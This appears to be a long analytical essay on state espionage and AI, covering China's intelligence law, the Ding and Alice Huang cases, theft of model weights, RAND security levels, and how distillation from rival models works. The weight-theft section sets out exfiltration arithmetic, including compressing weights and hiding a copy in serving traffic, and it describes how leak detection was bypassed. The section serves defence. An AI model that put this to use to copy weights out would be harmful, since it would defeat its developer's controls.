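The strongest recent allegation about AI hardware concerns the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that its minister, Chen Yixin, set up a team to help overcome export controls. According to current and former officials from several governments, the team reports directly to Chen, collects intelligence on the chip industry and helps Chinese companies smuggle chips. If so, a state agency runs the spying and at least supports the smuggling. But the officials spoke anonymously. Beijing has also denied the espionage claims in the related case of Alice Huang, a businesswoman close to Nvidia's former chief executive, calling them "pure fabrication". Chen did write in a party journal in April about obtaining technologies that China cannot get by "asking, buying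 or pleading", which fits either the officials' account or a campaign to develop the chips at home.

Hackers for hire are harder to classify, because a state may order some of their thefts and pay for others only afterwards. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, with breaking into some targets at the request of Chinese security agencies and into others on their own initiative. The department alleged that i-Soon then tried to sell the agencies what it had stolen, at $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account.

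American agencies are not always this specific. In August 2026, the NSA (2026) described QTFY, a group that trades hacking tools in freelance markets, as "China-linked", which could fit almost any level. According to a Chinese state-media report, *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), the Justice Department and the FBI said that "state-sponsored" hackers had used the group's platforms. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that the American statement lacked evidence and that China fights hacking under its own laws. "State-sponsored" is also CISA's standard label for groups such as Salt Typhoon, which it accuses of entering telecommunications networks around the world. Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the sponsor gave orders or bought the results.

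American agencies allege only that Beijing was aware of the distillation, and China's commerce ministry calls their advisory groundless, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The July talks in Chengdu would show that Beijing tolerated the distillation only if its regulators could have stopped the companies. It is unclear whether the regulators had that power if the companies broke only a foreign seller's terms.

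### Whether the National Intelligence Law settles the matter

Many people in Washington would not use the scale. They argue that no Chinese company can be independent of the state, because the PRC's *National Intelligence Law* (June 2017) puts every company at the state's disposal. Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work", and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help.

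Tanner (2017) makes the argument best in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. He points out that earlier Chinese security laws mostly required people to help stop foreign spies, whereas the National Intelligence Law requires them to help China's own. The law doesn't define "intelligence", and it ties intelligence work to Xi's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which includes economics and technology. Officials may detain people who obstruct them, and the law gives no one an explicit right to refuse. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes further and claims that the Communist Party announced in 2017 that it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets.

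The law obliges people to help with intelligence work when asked, but it does not instruct them to go out and steal. The Chinese legal scholar Gu Bin has defended it on roughly this ground, saying it does not authorise pre-emptive spying. The Diplomat (2019) replied that nobody should ignore the historical context in which Chinese citizens would read such a law.

Another objection is that the 2017 law changed less than its critics suppose. Tanner himself notes that officials already had many of these powers under the Counterespionage Law of 2014 and the Cybersecurity Law. The party also had many ways to pressure companies without any statute. If the state could already demand help, the law is poor evidence that it began doing so in 2017.

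Other governments compel companies too. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies can order communications companies to help them monitor foreigners abroad, and the companies usually have to keep it secret. Tanner answers that American companies have challenged government demands in federal court, while the Chinese law provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand. That makes it easier for American companies to resist, but both countries impose a duty to help.

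Chinese companies have sometimes resisted anyway, which an arm of the state would not do. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. A year later regulators stopped the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which may have been a consequence of the refusal.

The argument that a legal duty to help makes an organisation part of the state is also too broad, because it would make the Shanghai office of an American bank part of the Chinese state. The US counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that Chinese laws may compel the Chinese employees of American companies in China to assist intelligence work.

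Under the law, the security services can probably ask to see whatever a Chinese laboratory obtains. This is a good reason to worry about where stolen weights might end up, but it doesn't show who arranged the theft.

Evidence of what Chinese agencies do would be more useful than the statute. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* reports that Western officials describe a campaign that mobilises agencies, private companies and citizens. It cites one European agency's estimate that 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state, but that number presumably includes many who work on domestic surveillance. CBS News' *China says 3 foreign spy plots foiled* mentions earlier reporting that the Ministry of State Security's top target is China's own people. The headcount is therefore a poor measure of how much technology China takes.

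### Spying for security and spying for companies

The American government accepts spying to protect the country but objects to spying to help companies make money, and claims to do only the first. President Obama wrote this distinction into a directive in January 2014. Agencies could collect foreign companies' secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage. They could still spy on companies to detect sanctions violations, for example.

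Two cases show how American officials apply the distinction. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies including Westinghouse and US Steel, partly to help Chinese state-owned competitors. Beijing said the charges were invented. A year later, American officials blamed China for stealing about 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which Beijing also denied. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for taking the sort of files his own agencies would have taken.

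Obama and Xi adopted a version of the distinction in September 2015. Their governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", such as companies' trade secrets, if the aim was to help businesses or industries compete (Conventus Law, 2015).

Each part of that promise leaves something out. "Cyber-enabled" excludes bribing an engineer to walk out with a hard drive. "Conduct or knowingly support" covers theft that a government runs, directs or knowingly pays for, but not theft that it merely tolerates. A government that steals a company's designs for its army does not break the agreement. Distillation happens over the internet, but the two sides dispute whether it is "theft of intellectual property". The governments also agreed to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, according to the Congressional Research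 Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. Ignoring a well-supported complaint would therefore at least violate the spirit of the agreement, although it was a political commitment with no penalty for breaking it.

The evidence that the agreement worked is mixed. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

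Critics say the distinction suits the United States, because a country whose companies lead in technology has less need to steal for them and gives up little by promising not to. The Chinese idea of comprehensive security, which includes the economy, also leaves little room for a category of purely commercial secrets.

### American spying on Chinese technology

The best-documented American operation against a Chinese technology company targeted Huawei, which makes network equipment and, more recently, AI chips. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. According to the reports, the agency monitored executives' communications and obtained the source code of some products and a list of more than 1,400 customers. It wanted to find out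 whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to exploit Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it.

The White House replied that it did not give intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. The published documents did not show the source code reaching any of Huawei's rivals, so the operation could be consistent with Obama's distinction. It still ranks at the top of the scale of state involvement, and the NSA took trade secrets by any ordinary definition. American companies could also benefit without seeing Huawei's code, because intelligence about a foreign company can inform restrictions that drive it out of a market.

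Beijing's accusations have become more detailed since then. In April 2025 it accused three American agents of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games in Harbin, as CBS News notes, and police there linked them to attacks on Huawei. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's official time. Networks, banks and power grids depend on accurate time. The ministry said the Americans had exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service from March 2022 to get into staff members' phones, then used stolen passwords to reach the centre's computers and deployed 42 hacking tools in 2023 and 2024. In August 2026 Lin called this preparation for possible destructive attacks and said Washington had never responded, according to Feng.

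There is less public evidence for this charge than for the Huawei operation, which reporters documented from the NSA's own files. Even if the charge is true, spying on the time centre is not commercial theft, because the centre is critical infrastructure. It would still undercut any suggestion that only China breaks into the other country's networks.

In September 2026 Chen extended the charge to AI, writing that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI tools, including intelligent web crawlers and data mining, to collect large amounts of trade secrets, key national data and personal information, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*. In the quoted passages, he named no agency, victim or stolen secret. Crawling public web pages is usually lawful research, so some of what he described may not be espionage.

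### The distinction applied to frontier AI

The weights of a frontier model can be both a military and a commercial secret, which makes them harder to classify than a submarine's sonar or a soft-drink recipe. A model that writes marketing copy for paying customers may also be able to find flaws in an enemy's software. Chen singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for hacking abilities that could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

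By the American standard, his officers would be spying for security if they stole the weights of Mythos to learn what the model could do to Chinese power stations, but stealing for a company if they gave a copy to Alibaba to help it sell cloud services. To study the model, though, the ministry would need a lot of chips and good engineers, and many of the people best able to help work at companies like Alibaba. After a few months they would have learned things that helped with Alibaba's next Qwen model, whatever anybody had intended. Since the 2015 commitment depends on intent, Beijing could say it had kept its word, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. The NSA would face the same temptation if it obtained an unreleased Chinese model and asked an American laboratory to evaluate it.

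Both governments are also widening what they treat as a security issue. *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击* (刘, 2026) cites Liu Dian of Fudan University, who thinks the September advisory matters most because it turned distillation from a dispute over terms of service into a matter of national security. If American models are strategic assets, as US agencies now suggest, a foreign service that steals them can more plausibly claim to be doing the kind of spying that Washington accepts.

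The distinction still works for secrets with little military use, such as a laboratory's prices or customer lists. For weights, it probably survives only as a ban on passing stolen material to companies. That would have some value, but it would still permit the theft itself. A ban on taking weights for any purpose would remove the need to prove intent, but both countries' spy agencies would have to give up a target they badly want.

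### When economic espionage can be justified

The philosopher Cécile Fabre proposes a different test in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022). She defines economic espionage as "the practice of acquiring secrets from private economic actors" and argues that it is justified only as a means of protecting people's fundamental rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources they need for a flourishing life.

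Fabre's main example is a war in which Blue is the unjust aggressor against Green. One company supplies Blue's forces with weapons and another supplies them with computer systems. Green is losing because its own companies cannot keep up. Fabre argues that Green may steal the Blue companies' secrets, and may even use their research, because Blue is wrongfully threatening people's fundamental rights. In *Reply to Critics*, Fabre (2023) makes clear that helping Green's companies win customers would not be a good enough reason.

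Bellaby criticises this defence in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*. According to Fabre's reply, he argues that most economic espionage serves companies rather than threatened citizens, and that even spying to protect Green's infrastructure often damages infrastructure that innocent people in Blue depend on. Fabre agrees that theft for competitive advantage is hard to reconcile with the duty not to harm the innocent deliberately. But she answers that Green could use what it learns to fight the war more effectively, for example by developing new weapons, without attacking Blue's infrastructure. If the harms still proved disproportionate, she says, she would have to reject economic espionage and any other equally harmful spying.

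The American distinction depends on whether the spying is meant to benefit a company, whereas Fabre's test depends on whether it protects someone from a wrongful threat. Both rule out stealing a rival's model to sell a cheaper one. But Fabre's test is stricter about security, because a government cannot justify spying just by calling its purpose military. If the NSA had good reason to think Huawei was helping to prepare an unjust attack, it could justify looking for the company's military ties. It would need a separate justification for using Huawei's equipment to spy on each country that had bought it.

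In the AI contest, each government sees itself as Green. A Chinese official might say that American superintelligence would threaten the fundamental rights of China's people, and an American official might say the same about Chinese superintelligence. But neither falling behind in a commercial race nor losing global influence violates anyone's fundamental rights. To meet Fabre's standard, an official would need good reason to expect a wrongful attack or something comparable, and it isn't enough that a rival could one day carry one out. That case is much easier to make for stealing test results that show what a model can do to hospitals and power grids than for stealing the model itself. Stealing the model also puts a second copy of the weights outside its makers' control, which gives criminals another chance to steal them.

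## Theft by insiders, intruders and recruited sources

An AI company can lose its secrets to an employee who copies them, a hacker who breaks in, or someone close to the company whom an intelligence service has recruited. Criminals and competitors also use insiders and hackers, so knowing how a secret got out doesn't establish who wanted it. The public evidence is uneven. A federal court has examined one insider's theft in detail, but the most prominent allegation about a recruited source rests on intelligence the American government has not published.

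### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of this information to his personal Google Cloud account.

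The pages explained how Google builds and runs the machines that train its models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists secrets about the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them on a single job. The secrets did not include a model, and a company that had all of them would still have needed chips, data and its own training run to make one. But it could have skipped some of the trial and error of getting thousands of chips to work together.

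According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which got them past Google's leak-detection software. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu discussed making him its chief technology officer in mid-2022, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. He did not tell Google about either. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned Google's computing platform, followed by the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern scan his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files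 to his own computer.

In March 2024, prosecutors indicted Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A new indictment in February 2025 raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

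Prosecutors offered several kinds of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. His presentations to investors cited Beijing's policies promoting AI. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". The Justice Department also said the trial evidence showed that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips.

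On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence official, called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage and said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage, less than seven months after he was convicted of it. Chhabria had earlier told prosecutors it was a "real stretch" to find that Ding meant to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded the files, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported that Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

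The acquittal depended on timing. Ding finished the uploads in spring 2023 but didn't apply to the talent programme until late that year. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". That intent came too late to show what he had in mind when he took the files. The judge also saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he planned to give the secrets to anyone in it.

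The jury's view has some merit. People rarely write down why they are stealing something, so jurors often have to infer a thief's intentions from what he does later. Someone planning to build supercomputers in China would also expect the state to be an important customer. But a judge may overturn a verdict like this only if no rational jury could have reached it on the evidence, and Chhabria, who had presided over the whole trial, thought that was the case here.

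Prosecutors needed to prove only Ding's knowledge or intent, and they could not prove either for the period that mattered. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summarises the ruling more loosely, as a finding that they never proved he was working for China. Rozhavsky's "on behalf of China's government" was a much stronger claim than the one prosecutors had to prove, and he made it about the best-documented AI theft case available.

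On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and went above the standard range of zero to six months. Federal sentencing ranges for theft rise with the victim's loss, so the court probably attributed little financial loss to the theft, perhaps because Google still had its files. The sentence was far below the statutory maximum of ten years for each theft count.

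Ding is appealing against his conviction. As of August, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal against the acquittal. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities and that the theft was apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms. The sanctions don't contradict the acquittal, since a government can punish companies for profiting from theft without claiming that another government was behind it.

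The proven facts do not clearly show even the lowest level on the scale of state involvement, at which a government merely benefits. The trial was about Ding's intentions, and the judge's findings do not identify anything a Chinese agency received. American developers also accuse one another of theft. In 2025 xAI alleged in court that former employees had taken its secrets to OpenAI, which rejected the claim.

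### Alice Huang and Nvidia

The theft in Ding's case was clear, but the link to the Chinese state was not. In Alice Huang's case, American officials say that a Chinese spy agency was involved, but nobody has publicly shown that it obtained a secret.

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese businesswoman and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Megaspeed buys Nvidia hardware and is under investigation over whether it diverted chips to China. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He has acknowledged a personal relationship with her from late 2024 to early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, so she worked for an Nvidia customer during part of the relationship.

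In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, by Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, later added details from people briefed on the intelligence. A memo that reached senior Trump administration officials in the spring cited intelligence that she was spying for the Ministry of State Security. The people briefed said the ministry had recruited her to collect intelligence on Huang because it wanted to learn more about American AI chips and potentially influence Nvidia to push for its most advanced chips to be made available to China.

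Some of this apparently came from surveillance. According to Business Today's *Who is Alice Huang*, American agencies intercepted her communications with a US citizen and later learned that he was Jensen Huang through "unmasking", in which officials obtain the concealed name of an American in an intelligence report. The intercepted messages would probably be good evidence that the two were in contact, which he doesn't dispute. But judging whether she was working for anyone requires intelligence that outsiders cannot read.

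Officials' claims also vary in strength. "Recruited" and "asset" imply that she had an agreement with the ministry. In December, KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported only that US officials say she "had contact with" a Chinese spy agency, which could be true of many people who do business in China. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected Chinese spy at center of Jensen Huang affair surfaces in Beijing* says it is unclear whether Chinese intelligence assigned her to target him or used an existing relationship. If the ministry assigned her, it directed an operation against an American company, whereas if it only questioned her afterwards, perhaps without giving her much choice, it used her as a source but did not plan the relationship.

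It is also unknown what, if anything, she passed on. Mint's *Nvidia responds to report on CEO Jensen Huang-alleged Chinese spy interactions* noted that the first New York Times report did not establish that Jensen Huang knowingly shared sensitive information with her or that Nvidia's trade secrets reached the Chinese government. A chief executive's confidant might learn about coming products, which customers would get scarce chips first, or what the White House had told him about export rules. None of that would let a Chinese company copy an Nvidia chip, but some of it would help Beijing plan around American policy.

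In *Alice Huang*, the businessman and writer Desmond Shum (2026) doubts that Huang was a spy. He suspects she was mainly a commercial fixer who may also have served as a "white glove", a Chinese term for someone who fronts for other people's business interests. He draws on more than two decades of business in China and on Chinese-language investigations into her earlier deals, which repeatedly used intermediaries and layers of ownership. He also points out that no court has heard an espionage case against her.

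Shum's account explains why somebody like her would buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. But it doesn't rule out the officials' account, because an intelligence service would want to talk to a fixer with access to Nvidia's chief executive. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed doesn't settle the matter either, because the authorities said on 31 October that they had not investigated her over intelligence links, according to Outlook India.

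The claim that she was meant to influence chip policy is harder to assess. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that she had asked for a job with Nvidia in China and thought the company's position there "really needed to be enhanced", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says Alice Huang sought job*. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had described it as a government relations job and said she asked for it during Jensen Huang's trip to China with Trump. A businesswoman who had recently left her employer and knew Nvidia's chief executive would want such a job whether or not she was an agent told to gain influence over the company.

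Nvidia also had plenty of its own reasons to lobby for sales to China. After Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, the company designed slower versions for Chinese customers within months, about two years before the relationship began. Jensen Huang persuaded Trump in January 2026 to allow sales of more advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted in Chinese* (2026), but he could be expected to do that whether or not a spy had encouraged him.

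Nvidia first said the meetings were routine. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, said that Jensen Huang talks to thousands of customer executives every year, and that customers such as Megaspeed receive "zero information relevant to national security". Huang later weakened that account by acknowledging his relationship with the suspected spy. On 1 December he told two House committees that he had not believed she was a spy and did not think he had given her "sensitive or confidential information", according to *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy* (The Korea Times, 2026). He also said the government had never given him a defensive briefing, which is a formal warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting someone.

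If he is right about the briefing, the officials' account doesn't explain why no one warned Nvidia. The memo circulated in the spring, and The New York Times reported that Trump was briefed but took no action. Officials may have doubted the intelligence, or they may have wanted to keep watching her without alerting anyone. Nvidia argues that the government would have warned it of a genuine threat. But agencies often protect a source by not warning the victim, so their silence is only weak evidence that there was no threat.

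The committee of independent directors running Nvidia's inquiry with outside lawyers has not published any findings. In late November, before the inquiry had finished, the board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and declared that his return posed "no national security risk". The board based this assurance on "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China 'spy' affair row*. Trump, who owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock by Reuters' count, had pressed for the reinstatement. The assurance is therefore weak evidence about what Alice Huang learned.

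Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness". Lawmakers also said that Teter had contradicted Huang in separate testimony, although both interviews were private. Their complaints are mostly about Huang's candour and Nvidia's controls, and even if true, they would not show that she was working for the ministry.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, denied the allegation and called the reports "baseless and purely slanderous smears". Megaspeed said media reports about its business were "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Rediff's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in 2025*, and hired outside lawyers to investigate. Alice Huang has not replied to requests for comment from The New York Times or ABC News, and Reuters could not reach her. She is reportedly in Beijing, and the United States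 and China have no extradition treaty, so an American court is unlikely to test the evidence soon.

Based on public information, it seems likely that American agencies sincerely suspected her, since a memo about their suspicions circulated well before the scandal. It is much less certain that the ministry assigned her to target Jensen Huang, and the evidence that she obtained anything valuable is even weaker.

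### Breaking in to steal model weights

Ding took documents, and the alleged operation against Nvidia sought information about chips. An intruder who reached a developer's most protected machines could take a finished model.

An intruder first needs a way in, perhaps by tricking an employee, using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in a supplier's software. The intruder must then reach the machines that hold the weights, obtain permission to read them, and copy a very large file without anyone noticing. State agencies have the patience to do this and can combine methods, for instance by recruiting an employee to give them access. They have also broken into companies much larger than most AI laboratories. In 2023 hackers whom American officials linked to China obtained a key for forging Microsoft logins and read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. A government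 review board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. Beijing denied involvement.

Laboratories particularly fear losing model weights because they cannot undo the loss. A stolen model keeps working for as long as the thief has chips to run it on, whereas a company can change a stolen password and a stolen design soon becomes outdated. The developer cannot see what people ask the stolen copy or cut off dangerous users. The thief can also retrain the copy for a tiny fraction of the original training cost, removing any refusals the developer relied on to stop people from planning cyberattacks with it.

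The size of the file gives defenders an advantage. Copying out the 2-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, a typical speed for a home connection, and under half an hour over a data centre's 10-gigabit link. But if the developer limits outgoing data from the machines holding the weights to 1 megabit a second, the theft takes about six months. By then somebody would probably have noticed, and the model would be much less valuable.

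Thieves could compress each weight from 16 bits to four, with some loss of quality, which would reduce the 44 hours to 11. They could also hide the copy among the company's ordinary traffic. If a million customers are reading answers at once, each receiving 200 characters a second, the service is sending out about 200 megabytes a second, enough to carry all 2 terabytes in under three hours. A developer therefore has to make sure that the machines holding the weights can send out only short answers through a few closely watched connections, and that nobody can carry off a hard drive, because capping total traffic isn't enough.

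Limits on outgoing data would hardly have slowed Ding. If each of his 2,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, they would have totalled 200 megabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. Stopping someone like him depends on restricting who can read which documents and noticing odd behaviour, and both make honest engineers' work harder.

### Security levels

The most widely used benchmark for protecting weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand.

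| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
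| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and letting staff use a model without being able to copy it. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

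The companies have made modest claims about their own security. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, including early limits on outgoing data. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In the September 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations did not measure how well Google protected the models it already had.

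Both documents are more than a year old, and security may have improved since. But when they came out, neither company claimed it could stop a determined effort by the Chinese or American intelligence services. Anthropic's exclusions are especially important because a state that badly wanted the weights would target the company directly and might well recruit an insider.

Google's threat researchers warned in September 2026 about attacks on AI companies and named "proprietary AI models and source code" among the targets, according to CNN. They listed extortion, espionage and "resource theft" as motives, and counted cloud compute quotas as targets alongside model weights. A thief who takes over a company's quota can run AI at its expense without copying any of its secrets. Google sells security services, so it has some interest in emphasizing the danger, but it also investigates many break-ins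 and has weights of its own to protect. The warning is credible evidence that attackers want these things, though it doesn't show how often they succeed or how many of them work for governments.

The evidence described here includes no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. Ding took information about computing systems, and the allegation against Alice Huang concerns chips and influence. The passages CNN quotes from Google's report describe what attackers want but do not name a government that succeeded.

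Weights have also leaked without anyone hacking the developer, after it shared them with outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody posted them online. In 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee at one of its customers had leaked an older model.

A successful state theft might never become public, because a competent spy leaves few traces and the victim has reasons to keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions, though not from the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked there, warned the board that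 the company was not doing enough to stop China from stealing its secrets. The New York Times revealed the break-in more than a year after it happened.

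## Distillation and the accusations against Chinese companies

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. A rival needs only a working account to distil a model, because the developer itself sends out the answers, whereas stealing the model's weights requires getting past the developer's defences.

### How distillation works

The student's developer first chooses prompts, concentrating on tasks its own model does badly, such as fixing bugs in large programs, and generates thousands of variations. It sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the useless ones, such as refusals, duplicates and code that fails its tests. It then trains the student on the remaining answers, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

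Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate, and academics commonly distil commercial models for research.

A company that distils its own model can use more than the text. At each step a language model gives every fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. The smaller numbers are useful too, because they show the student which mistakes are nearly right. In the classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities by minimising the loss

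L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for fragment i and qᵢ is the student's. If the student gives the three cities 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss is about 0.60. It reaches its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Hinton and his colleagues also made the runners-up count for more. A model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each fragment, and they divided these scores by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities:

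pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 2, the teacher's 90%, 8% and 2% become roughly 69%, 21% and 10%. The student's scores get the same treatment. When the correct answers were known, they combined this loss with the ordinary one:

L = αT²(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + (1 − α)(−ln q_correct)

Here α sets the weight given to the teacher's probabilities, q_correct is the student's probability for the right answer at the ordinary temperature of 1, and T² compensates for the weaker training signal that softened probabilities give.

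A rival on the other side of an API cannot do this. Some APIs report probabilities for the few likeliest fragments, but not for the whole vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. Two developers also usually cut words into fragments differently, so the numbers wouldn't line up. The rival therefore has to use ordinary supervised training, which treats the teacher's answer as if a human expert had written it:

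L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th fragment of the answer. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, and training pushes the student towards complete certainty in that answer. The student learns that Sydney was the runner-up only if the rival asks the question repeatedly and gets "Sydney" about 8% of the time. Averaged over enough answers, this loss equals the classic one at T = 1, so a rival with only the text can learn much the same things but needs many more answers.

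A student model learns much more from worked reasoning than from final answers. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 204, training on "204" teaches the student almost nothing about how to solve the next one. A ten-page solution contains thousands of fragments of text, each an example of what to do next, including places where the teacher model went back to correct a mistake. Without a teacher, the developer has to rely on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. A weak model may fail every time, and when it succeeds, the only feedback is that several pages of work led to a correct answer.

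In January 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition. The same Qwen model, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, solved 47%.

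Answers are also cheap. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $50 per million fragments of output from Fable, its best generally available model, according to Fortune (2026). At that price, 800,000 answers of 5,000 fragments each would cost $200,000, plus a smaller charge for the prompts.

This gives developers a good reason to hide their models' reasoning. Customers now see a summary of Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. A rival can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts or write exercises and tests for the student. American accusations of distillation often include these uses, although the student isn't imitating the teacher's answers in either case.

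### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told the House of Representatives' China committee that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026), and that some of the methods were new and disguised. Lawfare noted that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

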